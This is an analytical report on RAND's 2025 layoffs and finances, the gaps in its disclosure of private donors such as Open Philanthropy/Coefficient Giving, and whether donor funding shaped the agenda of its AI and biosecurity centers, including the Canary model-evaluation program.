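RAND laid off 192 people worldwide in October 2025, including 73 of about 800 at its Santa Monica headquarters, according to *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025). Those 73 held 43 different job titles and included policy analysts, social scientists and engineers. The layoffs came to more than 11% of RAND's global workforce, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. InfluenceWatch still carries a claim that RAND laid off nearly a third of its Santa Monica staff, though the local newspaper that reported this issued a correction.

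RAND spokesman Jeremy Rawitch gave no reason at first. He later described a "difficult but necessary decision" to return to "staffing levels of a few years ago." He did not blame federal cuts. Neither report gives the number of people, if any, who left the AI centers.

RAND's costs had grown too fast, judging by its accounts. Revenue from contracts and grants was flat in fiscal 2025, at $426.2 million compared with $426.5 million the year before, while expenses rose by $79.9 million, or 17%. Since fiscal 2022, personnel costs had grown by 36%, but contract and grant revenue by only 11%. Setting aside restricted gifts, RAND went from a surplus of $26.8 million to a shortfall of $13.3 million, even though it had $36.2 million more in usable gifts than the year before.

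Some signs point to weaker government demand. Revenue from ordinary contracts, most of them federal, fell by about 5%, from $353.1 million to $335 million, though a rise in grants offset most of the loss. Government grants that RAND had won but not yet earned fell from $79.9 million in 2022 to $63.1 million in 2025, but most of that decline came before the Trump administration took office. Federal agencies' share of RAND's American contract and grant revenue, however, rose from 89% to 92%.

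In its latest accounts, which the auditor signed on April 10, 2026, RAND said it anticipated no significant contract terminations. This is weak reassurance, since the fiscal 2023 accounts contain an identical sentence. The latest accounts' list of events after the end of the fiscal year mentions no lost contract, but this proves little because the list also leaves out the October layoffs. RAND's fiscal 2026 accounts will probably not appear until the spring of 2027. So far, the public evidence shows job cuts and flat contract income, but no large federal cut aimed at RAND.

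RAND was exposed to cuts at some agencies. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the Education Department had terminated 108 research contracts from February 2025 without consulting the institute's acting director. The report does not name RAND among the contractors. RAND spent $6.5 million of Education Department awards in fiscal 2025, about 1% of its total expenses, so losing all of it would not explain the layoffs. Civilian agencies as a group are a larger source of revenue. In Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025), a ranking of federal contractors, they provided $91.8 million of RAND's $262.9 million in federal contract revenue.

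### Who gains bargaining power

The government still matters much more to RAND as a whole than any donor does, and it can withdraw work abruptly. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does work similar to RAND's, then received notice that the Pentagon was ending all of its tasks for that office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. RAND's managers have reason to think the same could happen to RAND.

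A large donor's promise to RAND can now be about as big as a sponsor's order for one year of research. The Air Force's order for RAND's core research in fiscal 2025 was worth $31.7 million, according to HigherGov, slightly less than the largest donor had promised but not yet paid. Donors may take as many as five years to pay, though about half of all the outstanding money was due within a year.

These promises are unconditional, so the donors' remaining leverage is their choice of whether to promise more. Conditional grants give funders more control because they can withhold or reclaim the money if RAND does not meet the terms. In September 2025, RAND had $20.4 million in conditional grants from foundations and other private bodies that it had not yet counted as revenue, up from $11.7 million a year earlier.

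If government contracts shrink, donors will gain bargaining power, especially in the AI centers, where they already seem to pay for much of the work. RAND will have fewer other ways to pay the same researchers and will depend more on each renewal of donor funding.

Government sponsors would still have influence over the AI centers, even over research that donors pay for entirely. RAND received $334.2 million from federal agencies in fiscal 2025, so a donor-funded AI report that angered the Pentagon or the White House could cost it far more than the donor gave. This gives RAND's leaders a reason to resist donor demands that would damage its reputation with the government, but also a reason to soften findings that the administration would dislike.

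## What RAND discloses about its donors

To judge whether a donor influenced a RAND report, an outsider needs to know how much the donor gave and whether its money paid for that report. RAND publishes the names of its larger donors and the total of all gifts, but not the amount from each donor. For Coefficient Giving, the amounts come from the funder's own records. Several public records each hold part of the answer:

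| Record | What a reader learns about a large private donor | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's list of funders | Name; whether a gift was unrestricted or directed | Amount, date, purpose |
| RAND's public tax return | Total contributions from all private sources | Names |
| Funding information for each report | The source of support, in as much detail as RAND chooses | Each donor's share |
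| Donor's grants database | Amount, month, purpose and terms | Which reports the money paid for |
| Donor's tax return, if the donor is a private foundation | Payments to RAND by name and amount | Money sent through other charities |

### The list of funders updated in October 2026

RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and its website lists those that provided more than $100,000 in fiscal 2025. The list has 60 grantmakers and 35 donor entries, 7 of them under "Unrestricted Gifts" and 28 under "Directed Gifts." It gives no amounts, so a reader can't distinguish a donor of just over $100,000 from a donor of $10 million. RAND's accounts show that one donor still owed about $35 million in promised gifts at the end of that year, but the list doesn't show which donor it was.

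RAND lists Coefficient Giving's entry under unrestricted gifts as "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)." The trust is a public charity that runs donor-advised funds, accounts from which it makes grants on a donor's recommendation. The trust is legally the giver, and RAND could have listed its name alone. Six of the 35 entries are for charities that run such accounts, including Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable, and RAND names who recommended the grant only in this one.

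RAND was therefore more open about Coefficient than about comparable donors, but readers need some background to understand the entry. The funder called itself Open Philanthropy throughout fiscal 2025, and that name is not on the list. Good Ventures is missing too, although its website lists a $2.5 million gift to RAND in May 2025. The money may have reached RAND through the trust, or RAND may have counted it in an earlier year, when Good Ventures first committed it. RAND doesn't say on the page whether it lists gifts by the date they were promised or paid.

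RAND can spend unrestricted gifts on AI as well as on general running costs, because "unrestricted" describes the donor's terms rather than how the money is used. The $6 million that Open Philanthropy gave in August 2024, for example, went entirely to one of RAND's AI centers.

Among other donors worried about AI, RAND lists Longview under unrestricted gifts, and Jaan Tallinn and Effektiv Spenden under directed gifts. It does not give the purposes of the directed gifts, so even these entries don't show whether the money was for AI.

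### Where the Canary grant fits

Coefficient's $10 million grant for Canary, dated September 2025, had a stated purpose, so it should not be among the unrestricted gifts. Yet Coefficient appears on the list only as a donor of unrestricted gifts.

RAND lists National Philanthropic Trust separately under directed gifts, without naming a recommender. This could be the Canary money. If so, RAND credited Coefficient for the money it could spend freely but not for the money given for a specific purpose. But the trust handles accounts for many donors, so its name alone is weak evidence that Coefficient was behind this gift.

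Timing is the simpler explanation. RAND's fiscal year ended on September 30, 2025, the same month as the grant, so if RAND received or recorded the money a few weeks later, the grant would belong on the next list. RAND also had little reason to name Coefficient in one category and hide it in another. The fiscal 2026 list should help settle the matter, because the Canary grant runs for three years and Coefficient ought to be listed there as a funder with a stated purpose.

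Even then, it might not appear under directed gifts. The High Tide Foundation, another Canary donor, is on the current list as a grantmaker. Unless High Tide also funded something else at RAND, money for the same project can fall under either heading.

RAND's donor page covers one year at a time, so it no longer shows how RAND listed Open Philanthropy in 2023 and 2024, when the funder made most of its published gifts. The practice is common among think tanks, according to *Big Ideas and Big Money*, the Quincy Institute's study of think tank funding, and it forces readers to search internet archives for older lists. RAND could keep those lists online at almost no cost.

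### What the tax return withholds

American charities file a Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. RAND's form for fiscal 2023, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists $321.8 million in government grants and $116.4 million in all other contributions, gifts and grants. RAND's audited accounts report $74.6 million in new contributions that year. The tax figure is probably higher because it includes research grants from foundations and universities, so readers can't work out total gifts from the return.

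RAND also had to file Schedule B, on which charities report their large contributors to the IRS, but the public has no right to see the names. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) make the whole schedule public only for private foundations and certain political organizations. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms that other charities generally don't have to disclose their contributors' names.

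Contribution amounts on Schedule B can be public unless they identify the contributor, according to *Can Schedule B be made available for Public Inspection?* (2024), a help page from the tax-filing service Tax990. That exception could apply to Open Philanthropy, RAND's largest AI donor. It has published the size of its gifts, so anyone who saw $10.5 million on the schedule could guess where it came from.

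Disclosure rules are stricter for the foundation that gives the money. Good Ventures Foundation must make its return public, so outsiders can see that it paid RAND $26.7 million in the year to June 2023. RAND's return includes that money in the $116.4 million but doesn't list it separately.

This check fails when a donor gives through a donor-advised fund. The trust's return would show its payment to RAND, but the trust doesn't have to reveal whose account the money came from. RAND's list shows that at least some of the money Coefficient recommends now goes through such a fund. Outsiders verifying these gifts will have to rely more on what Coefficient and RAND choose to publish.

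Federal funding is much better documented than private donations. RAND's (2026) audit of federal awards for fiscal 2025 includes a schedule of what it spent from agencies' awards, but there is no equivalent schedule for private donors. Even the totals reach the public late, because RAND (2026) did not post its fiscal 2025 tax return until July 2026, more than nine months after the year ended.

### Following the money behind one AI report

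RAND requires some disclosure for each report. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) tells research teams to report their "sources of support" clearly and as fully as feasible. Its *Research Integrity* promises "disclosure of the source of funding of published research." Neither text defines "source." A team that names a donor or client plainly complies, but on a loose reading, a team could also comply by writing only that gifts paid for the work.

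RAND also keeps a catalog of research that donors helped pay for, *Philanthropically Supported Research*, which contains 694 results on all subjects. One of them, *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, presents a formal model of how AI spreads, focusing on demand for it. In a note in the catalog, RAND writes that philanthropic contributions "support our ability to take the long view." The same note covers all 694 results and does not name any donors.

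The list of funders does not establish whether Coefficient helped pay for this report. Coefficient has one of the 7 entries under unrestricted gifts, but the money could also have come from one of the 28 entries for directed gifts or from a grantmaker. If the author did the work after September 2025, the list may not yet include the right donor. A funding statement that named several donors would narrow the search, but without amounts it would not show whose money paid for the author's time.

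The funder's database also gives the amounts and uses of its gifts. Open Philanthropy listed RAND's research fund on emerging technology and security among the uses of its gifts of October 2023 and May 2025. A model of how AI spreads fits that description well. But the entries name only programs, not reports, and Matheny or someone he put in charge decides within RAND which projects the fund supports. Coefficient's money plausibly paid for part of this report, but a reader can't confirm that from RAND's catalog and the funder's records.

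Grants for a single project are much easier to trace. The Carnegie Corporation describes a 24-month grant to RAND from 2025 for unofficial talks and research on a negotiated end to the war in Ukraine, so anyone who reads a RAND report from that project can find the grant behind it. Funding a defined project also gave Carnegie more say over the research question.

Disclosure can also fail because nobody notices it. The VentureBeat reporter who covered RAND's model weights study learned only afterward that Open Philanthropy had supported it, and may have overlooked a funding notice. Most people who read a news article about a RAND report never open the report, so they depend on the journalist to read the notice.

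### Rules on conflicts of interest and contact with donors

RAND says it avoids real and apparent conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. In its fiscal 2023 tax return, it reported that it had a written conflict policy, that it monitored and enforced the policy, and that its trustees, officers and key employees made annual disclosures.

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly deal with what individuals own or earn. The most detailed recent example is RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* (2026), a procedure that took effect on July 15. It covers the financial interests of investigators whose research is funded by certain federal health agencies, so it doesn't apply to donor-funded AI research. RAND's general policy does, and it would cover a researcher who owned shares in an AI company. A gift to RAND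 is different because no single researcher owns it, though a researcher's job may depend on it.

According to the Quincy Institute, RAND does not accept research funding or gifts from companies, or parts of companies, whose main business is supplying the Defense Department. The rule excludes one group with an interest in RAND's findings, which is a real sacrifice for an organization that works on defense. It does not cover somebody like Moskovitz, despite his past stake in Anthropic. It also does not stop RAND from working for technology companies in general, and RAND's clients in fiscal 2025 included Microsoft's Dutch business.

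Several donors have also been RAND trustees. David Porges, Leonard Schaeffer, Kenneth Feinberg and Donald Rice were trustees for all or part of fiscal 2023, and RAND lists all four as donors for fiscal 2025, alone or jointly with another person. Trustees of American nonprofits commonly give money to them. Coefficient's backers, Moskovitz and Tuna, were not trustees in fiscal 2023, and in this respect they were further from RAND's management than some much smaller donors.

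RAND's *Annual Giving* invites people to direct their support to "a research area or topic," so RAND openly lets donors influence its agenda at that level. Its published standards contain little about contact between donors and researchers. The 2022 standards encourage teams to consult people with a stake in the research throughout a project, but contain no rule on whether a donor may suggest a question to a team, meet its members or comment on a draft.

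Donors can influence a think tank's reports before publication. The Quincy Institute describes how the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, let the ambassador of one of its donors, the United Arab Emirates, comment on a draft report about American policy toward Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy reviewed RAND's drafts in this way, but readers have to take that on trust. By contrast, the Air Force's access to drafts of the studies it sponsors is on the public record.

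### How RAND compares with similar institutes

The Quincy Institute, which argues for a less militarized American foreign policy, gives think tanks up to five stars for openness about their funding. It studied 50 influential institutes and rated nine fully transparent, with four or five stars. Another 18 got no stars because they revealed almost nothing about their donors, and the remaining 23 were "partially transparent." RAND falls in this middle group because it publishes a list of donors but was not among the institutes named as fully transparent.

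The table applies Quincy's five questions to RAND's list for fiscal 2025.

| Question | RAND's list | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Does the institute publish a list of donors? | Yes | 1 |
| Is the list free of anonymous donors of $10,000 or more? | Unclear: RAND labels nobody anonymous, but it starts at $100,000 and omits the people behind most donor-advised funds | 0 or 1 |
| Does the institute update the list every year? | Apparently | 1 |
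| Does it give exact amounts? (worth two stars) | No | 0 |
| If not, does it sort donors into four or more ranges? | No | 0 |

That comes to two or three stars. RAND could earn another by grouping its donors into ranges by donation size, without disclosing exact amounts.

The Stimson Center, a foreign policy institute with dozens of funding sources, earned five stars for publishing a complete list of its funders each year, almost always with exact amounts. The Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which both work on defense and technology, received four stars. The Brookings Institution's disclosure is closer to RAND's. Brookings accepted just under $4 million in 2023 from nine sources it listed as anonymous, and it decides case by case whether a foundation or individual may stay unnamed.

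RAND is more open about its donors than the average think tank. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that only 35% of the North American institutes surveyed disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 75 foreign policy institutes in its expanded study named no donors.

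These ratings are limited evidence about RAND's AI work. The Think Tank Funding Tracker (2026), Quincy's database, records at least $1.7 billion for RAND from the US government since 2019, but it doesn't track foundations or individual donors, so its totals exclude Open Philanthropy's money. A good score also doesn't prove independence. The Center for a New American Security, which has four stars, received $250,000 in 2016 for a private report on an arms control arrangement that was blocking some of the United Arab Emirates' weapons purchases. The center's chief executive sent the proposal to the country's ambassador and asked whether it was what he "had in mind."

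### Should every report name its donors?

The best argument for naming donors in each report is that readers come across research one report at a time. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that journalists rarely mentioned conflicts of interest when they quoted experts from institutes with defense industry money. A donor list elsewhere on RAND's website is of little use to someone who doesn't suspect a connection. The Quincy Institute wants think tanks to volunteer when a funder may appear to benefit from policies their staff recommend. By that standard, it would have been worth disclosing that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he was recommending gifts to RAND.

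Witnesses before House committees have to fill in a form about possible conflicts of interest, though many ignore it. The Senate has no such requirement, so Alstott did not have to tell senators about Open Philanthropy's gifts when he recommended new rules on AI to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

Naming donors would also make it easier to test for influence. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of think tank staff and grant managers for their study of nuclear policy institutes, which Quincy cites. One grant manager said that recipients know "they might not be funded next time around if they're very disloyal." Such pressure leaves no written instruction. An outsider could look for it by comparing reports that a donor funded with similar reports that it did not, but only if RAND identifies which reports the donor funded.

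The arguments against naming donors are partly practical. Once RAND pools several unrestricted gifts, no particular donor has paid for a particular report. A notice listing every contributor would be long and would suggest that small donors had a role they never had. Naming only the largest could suggest that this donor commissioned the report or endorsed its recommendations. It could also encourage readers to dismiss sound research because they dislike the donor, as some critics of effective altruism seem ready to do.

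Some donors also want privacy, and RAND could lose their gifts if it named them. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which studies government spending, told Quincy that it honors donors' requests for anonymity unless the law forbids it. A donor may have harmless reasons for asking, such as wanting to avoid appeals from other charities.

These objections are weaker for RAND's AI centers than for RAND as a whole, because the centers probably depend much more on gifts and a few donors seem to provide most of that money. RAND could publish a yearly list for each center, showing the share of the center's budget that each major donor supplied, and refer to it in every report. This would avoid falsely attributing each report to a single donor, and RAND could leave out small donors to protect their privacy. Privacy is no reason to omit Coefficient's amounts, because Coefficient has already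 published most of them.

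## Whether donors changed what RAND studies

Outsiders can rarely trace a gift to a single RAND report, but they can trace most of Open Philanthropy's gifts to a program. If RAND started a program only when the money arrived, and no client was paying for similar work, the donor probably changed RAND's agenda. If RAND was already doing the work, the gift may just have paid for more of it.

| Program | What RAND already had | First published gift | Leader | Late 2026 |
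|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology policy training | No such program | April 2023 | Not named | Running as a fellowship |
| Research fund | No such fund | April 2023 | Matheny controls the gifts | Unclear; last gift May 2025 |
| China center | A donor-funded China institute from 2007 | October 2023 | Jude Blanchette | Running |
| Biosecurity | The Meselson Center, by December 2023 | May 2024 | Sella Nevo | Part of a merged center |
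| Technology and Security Policy Center | The center itself | August 2024 | Jeff Alstott | Part of the same merged center |
| Forecasting platform | A platform it took over in February 2024 | August 2024 | Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo | Closed |
| Canary | AI evaluations, from about mid-2023 | October 2024, from the Audacious Project | Run by Nevo's center | Running |

Good Ventures had approved much of this money by June 2023, before Open Philanthropy published most of the gifts. So a program that began before its gift was published may still have started with the donor's money. The Meselson Center is a likely example.

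### The fellowship and the research fund

Some of the people joined RAND before the gifts. Matheny took over RAND in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), a biography prepared for a Senate hearing, and Alstott joined the same year.

Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny would use the April 2023 gift to "launch" the training program and the research fund as new initiatives. The fund's effect is hard to judge because RAND has not identified the reports that the fund paid for. Much more is known about the training program, which became the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship.

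In 2023 Matheny told the podcaster Jordan Schneider, in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, that RAND had just invited applications for a fellowship, and that there were very few things like it in the research world. Fellows would choose how to spend about 80% of their time and would spend the other 20% on policy analysis for officials.

*Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a later listing on an effective altruism website, gives similar terms. Fellows usually stay six months, can renew for up to three years, and may spend at most one day a week on clients' projects. American fellows receive between $40,000 and $200,000. The center the program was named after no longer exists, but the same website still advertises the program, now as *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

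Most RAND researchers need a client or grantmaker to pay for their time, but Open Philanthropy's money let the fellows choose a question first. The donor did not pick their questions, but the fellowship limited them to technology and security and was listed under "global catastrophic risks." Readers of the website that carried the listing are more likely than most policy analysts to share the donor's priorities. The listing doesn't show where else RAND advertised or whom it hired.

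### How the two AI centers became one

On October 1, 2025, RAND merged the Technology and Security Policy Center with the Meselson Center to create the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST).

According to SCAI's conference biography *Jeff Alstott* (2025), Alstott was the founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center. The center studied how technologies such as AI and biotechnology change global competition and threats. Nevo led the Meselson Center, which worked on reducing the risks from biological threats and emerging technology. He was still leading it in April 2025, when he spoke at an event (transcript published by the Brookings Institution, 2025). He then became CAST's founding director.

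Biology is a large part of the merged center. RAND's *Staff* lists four research leads at CAST. Two cover biological risks or the overlap between AI and biology, and the other two cover AI policy and AI security. Alstott is not among the center's leaders.

RAND says much of the center's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors," which is the best evidence of how the center chooses its subjects. Across RAND as a whole, by contrast, it describes topics as largely driven by requests from clients and grantmakers. Donors have therefore paid for a center whose staff can start work that nobody commissioned. This gives the staff more freedom than an Air Force contract would, but only as long as donors like the kind of questions they ask.

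According to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), by March 2026 the Global and Emerging Risks division, which houses CAST, also had a center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). RAND lists 19 philanthropic supporters of the division, including Coefficient Giving and several of the smaller donors worried about AI.

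### The China center and the graduate school

In October 2023, Open Philanthropy made a gift to RAND that helped pay for what it called "a new research center focused on China studies." RAND named the center's first director, Jude Blanchette, in December 2024. He came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, where he had specialized in Chinese politics.

RAND was already studying China before it created the center. Sixteen years before Open Philanthropy's gift, the Tang foundation funded an institute on US-China relations whose subjects included currency, trade and investment, according to RAND's *$2 Million Gift from Cyrus Chung Ying Tang Foundation* (2007). Blanchette's chair also carries the Tang name. RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024) explains that his center was meant to expand RAND's existing China research and give more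 attention to domestic politics, the economy, population and other nonmilitary subjects. Little of that is about frontier AI, though the subjects include science and technology investment.

The Pardee RAND Graduate School also existed long before the gift. According to the school, it opened a campus near Washington and started a master's program in national security policy in 2024. Open Philanthropy's money may have helped fund this expansion, but Open Philanthropy publicly described the gift only as support for the school.

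### A forecasting platform with the same funder at three institutions

CSET, the Georgetown institute that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch, ran an earlier version of RAND's forecasting platform, called Foretell. *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) announced in January 2022 that Foretell had joined a larger program at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy had recommended almost $8 million for Maryland's forecasting platforms the previous September, according to Longterm Wiki's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. Luke Muehlhauser, the officer who investigated that grant, later recommended most of the AI gifts to RAND.

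RAND took over the Maryland program, INFER, in February 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). Six months later, RAND received a two-year gift for the platform. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* describes the gift as money that Matheny allocated at his discretion.

The platform asked the public and specialists for the probability of future events, then combined their answers into one estimate. Participants explained their reasoning and received accuracy scores once the outcome was known. In 2024 they made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). The subjects included Russian disinformation in Germany, security in Africa, and China's ability to build the machines that print advanced chips. Ying Yi Dang, a fellow from the technology policy program, worked on the chipmaking question.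 RAND planned to add questions on engineered pandemics in 2025.

By August 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative had shut down without giving a reason, leaving only an archive. Over seven seasons, probably including the years before it came to RAND, 3,433 people had made just over 200,000 forecasts. The same funder had supported forecasting at Georgetown, Maryland and RAND, and RAND's version ran for about the two years that its August 2024 gift was meant to cover. RAND may have closed it for other reasons, such as low demand or the need to cut costs after its layoffs. Still, this is the clearest case in which RAND probably would not have done the work without the donor. It is also the least controversial, since most of the questions from 2024 had nothing to do with AI catastrophes.

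### Canary and the evaluations before it

In Canary's tests of AI systems, METR measures how well the systems act on their own, while RAND focuses on how people could misuse them, especially to cause biological harm.

RAND had begun evaluating AI models before the Audacious Project's award. According to the Audacious Project's 2024 description, the two partners had already evaluated models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In a July 2026 interview published by RAND, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, Nevo said the evaluations had started three years earlier. That puts the start around mid-2023, when RAND already had money from Good Ventures. The Canary money enlarged an existing line of work, but earlier gifts may have helped to start it.

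The tests became more ambitious as the models improved. Nevo said Canary had worked out ways to evaluate open-source models. It had also found that testers miss many abilities unless they let a model act as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps. By 2026 Canary was also evaluating models that used remote automated laboratories to design and make biological products.

RAND supplements the Audacious Project award with its own discretionary research funds. This suggests that RAND's leaders wanted the work enough to spend money they could have used elsewhere, although some of those funds probably also came from donors.

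### Counting RAND's AI publications

A year-by-year count of RAND's AI publications by topic would be a better test. It would show whether research on catastrophic AI risk, model security and AI-enabled biological threats has grown faster than research on bias, jobs, health and military use. RAND does not appear to publish such a count. Longterm Wiki lists some of RAND's AI publications, mostly from 2024 and 2025, but the site is about AI risk, so its list probably overrepresents that topic.

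The studies that RAND mentioned under AI in *Looking Back on the Big Policy Stories of 2024* (2024) give a small sample. The table sorts them by main subject and counts each group of related studies once.

| Main subject | Number | What RAND mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Model security, testing and biology | 3 | Protecting model weights; red-teaming; machine learning and gene editing |
| Infrastructure, finance and information | 3 | Critical infrastructure; deepfakes and attacks on AI in finance; information integrity |
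| Using AI in organizations | 3 | Why AI projects fail; public views of government AI; the civilian and military AI workforce |
| General governance | 1 | Primers for American and European leaders |

At most three of the ten items fit the donor's main concerns, counting all the red-teaming work. None of the ten is mainly about bias, health or job losses. RAND chose what to include, so the sample is a better guide to what RAND wanted to publicize than to what it studied. The sample also leaves out classified work and gives a short commentary the same weight as a two-year project. It covers only one year, and there is no matching sample from 2022, so it can't show whether RAND's research changed.

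To do a proper count, a researcher would search RAND's catalog for the same terms in every year from 2019, read each result to find its main subject, and record who funded it. The researcher would have to report shares as well as totals, since almost every kind of AI research grew after 2022.

CAST's list of research areas is more one-sided than the review. Four of the eight are about biological threats or securing AI systems: AI and biology, AI security, resilience to biological incidents, and "mirror life," potential organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The other four are energy, computing power, technology policy and the use of AI to do CAST's own research. The list does not include bias, health care or jobs. CAST's recent work is a little broader. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a study of AI in a future war with China and a September 2026 paper on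 superintelligence.

### Three explanations for the new agenda

Open Philanthropy's funding may have led RAND to study questions it would otherwise have left alone. It may instead have supported work that Matheny, RAND's president, would have pursued anyway. Or RAND may have taken up these questions along with the rest of the field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These explanations can't be separated by timing, because Matheny's arrival, ChatGPT's release and the first published gift all came within about nine months.

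The evidence about Matheny is good. He had worked on these risks for years and brought in people who had too, and in April 2024 Open Philanthropy still cited his earlier career as a reason for its support. He also had some unconstrained money from elsewhere. In the 2023 interview, he said RAND might have more of this funding in absolute terms than early RAND or CSET had. He credited foundations and the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that commissioned long-range studies.

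But RAND also needed money to pay the researchers. Without the gifts, Matheny could probably have supported a few researchers on frontier AI, and perhaps sold some of the work to the government. It is much harder to see how he would have paid for a fellowship in which fellows spent only a fifth of their time working for clients.

Others in the field also turned to similar questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for tests of whether AI models could help with biological attacks, including about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, held a biosecurity workshop in March 2026, and *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026) lists the role of technological change among the workshop's main questions. The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House joined RAND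 in commissioning the papers on the race for artificial general intelligence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues).

None of these is an ideal comparison. AI companies have their own reasons to study misuse, and the Pennsylvania papers were a joint project with RAND. CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies would be closer matches, but Good Ventures had funded work at both. A good test would need a large policy institute that does similar work for government and has received no money from Good Ventures.

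RAND's government clients are a better comparison because they dealt with the same organization in the same years, and they did ask about AI. The Department of Homeland Security learned from a 2024 study what the public thought of government uses of AI, according to RAND's *Looking Back on the Big Policy Stories of 2024*. RAND's clients in fiscal 2025 included the State Department's envoy for critical and emerging technology. The RAND division that serves the defense secretary's office lists emerging technologies among its priorities.

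Government clients were also interested in catastrophes. In October 2024, RAND published an assessment of six threats that could set back human civilization, including AI, and announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security had requested the study to comply with a December 2022 law. That law came four months before the first published gift, so Congress already wanted an answer to a question much like the donor's.

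Given that study, RAND probably would not have ignored catastrophic AI risk without Open Philanthropy. But one assessment of six threats is a much smaller undertaking than a permanent center with its own fellows and a testing program. Most likely, Matheny chose the direction, wider interest in AI made it easier to defend, and donors paid for most of the expansion. If so, donors influenced the agenda even if they never suggested a research question.

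Internal records could show that the gifts changed RAND's research less than they seem to have, if RAND had offered the same work to federal clients and they had agreed to pay for it. The records could also show a larger effect, if those clients had refused or if Matheny changed his plans after talking to the funder.

### Who chooses the projects

RAND defends philanthropic funding by saying it allows research on questions that are "too big, too complex, or too new" for clients. This was convincing in 2023, because few officials knew what to ask about frontier models and it takes months to turn a question into an Air Force project. A donor could pay for research immediately, while officials were still learning what to ask.

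The defense has weakened since then. By 2026 AI was no longer new to RAND's clients at the Pentagon, the State Department and the British government. If CAST still relies on donors for much of its research, the reason may be that clients don't want to buy it, or that gifts reduce RAND's need to sell it. "Too big" may still apply to Canary, which has to keep developing tests as models change, but it doesn't explain why a short policy paper would need donor funding.

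Donors had also paid to start centers at RAND before Matheny arrived. The Charles Koch Institute paid to start a grand strategy center, which, according to RAND (2020), was meant to develop options that policymakers had not fully considered. That justification was nearly the same as the AI program's, though the Koch center is smaller. Its first leader, Miranda Priebe, still directs it, and it is now in the same division as CAST.

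Matheny told Schneider that most RAND researchers pick their own projects, organize themselves into teams and get little direction from above. A labor economist might join RAND to study American jobs and then move to a project on China's workforce. A paying client "owns" the question and RAND owns the results, though Matheny estimated that RAND persuades clients to accept a better question about a third of the time.

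Researchers' freedom to choose their projects is a good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy's officers or Matheny assigned topics to individual researchers. But researchers can choose only from projects that somebody will fund. If a donor pays for ten positions in AI security and nobody pays for one on biased hiring software, researchers who choose freely will still do more work on AI security.

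Matheny also said that "personnel is policy" and that hiring and promotion were among RAND's most important decisions. Some interview panels, particularly for jobs on long-term issues, asked candidates how they thought about compassion toward future generations. The question is reasonable for people who will study climate change or pandemics. It is also close to a central concern of effective altruists who worry about human extinction, and could unintentionally favor people from that movement.

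Jim Mitre's promotion gives the same division more say over the rest of RAND. According to RAND (2026), he ran Global and Emerging Risks until January 2026, when he became chief research officer, responsible for setting priorities for all of RAND's American research. His background is in defense strategy, and he spent more than a decade at the Pentagon, so RAND's long-standing defense work could explain his promotion at least as well as the influence of its newest donors.

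### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms

Fortune (2023) reported that critics of Open Philanthropy worried its focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. DailyAI relayed a similar complaint that RAND's focus could overshadow problems such as bias and copyright.

A gift for AI security can draw researchers away from work on bias, even if it takes no money from that work. RAND's researchers move between projects, and a machine learning specialist who joins a well-funded team at CAST has less time for a study of discrimination in lending. RAND also has to choose which work to promote to officials and journalists, who have limited attention. Its 2024 annual report, as summarized by RAND (2025), highlighted the security of AI systems alongside savings on COVID relief and a cheap way to prevent childhood deaths from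 diarrhea. The highlights in that summary did not include research on AI's present harms.

Some evidence counts against the idea that donors changed what RAND studies. The Technology and Security Policy Center itself published a paper on equity in AI standards by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues. RAND's 2024 studies of deepfakes and information integrity also addressed existing harms. The division's growth did not displace RAND's health research as a whole, since revenue from federal health agencies also rose.

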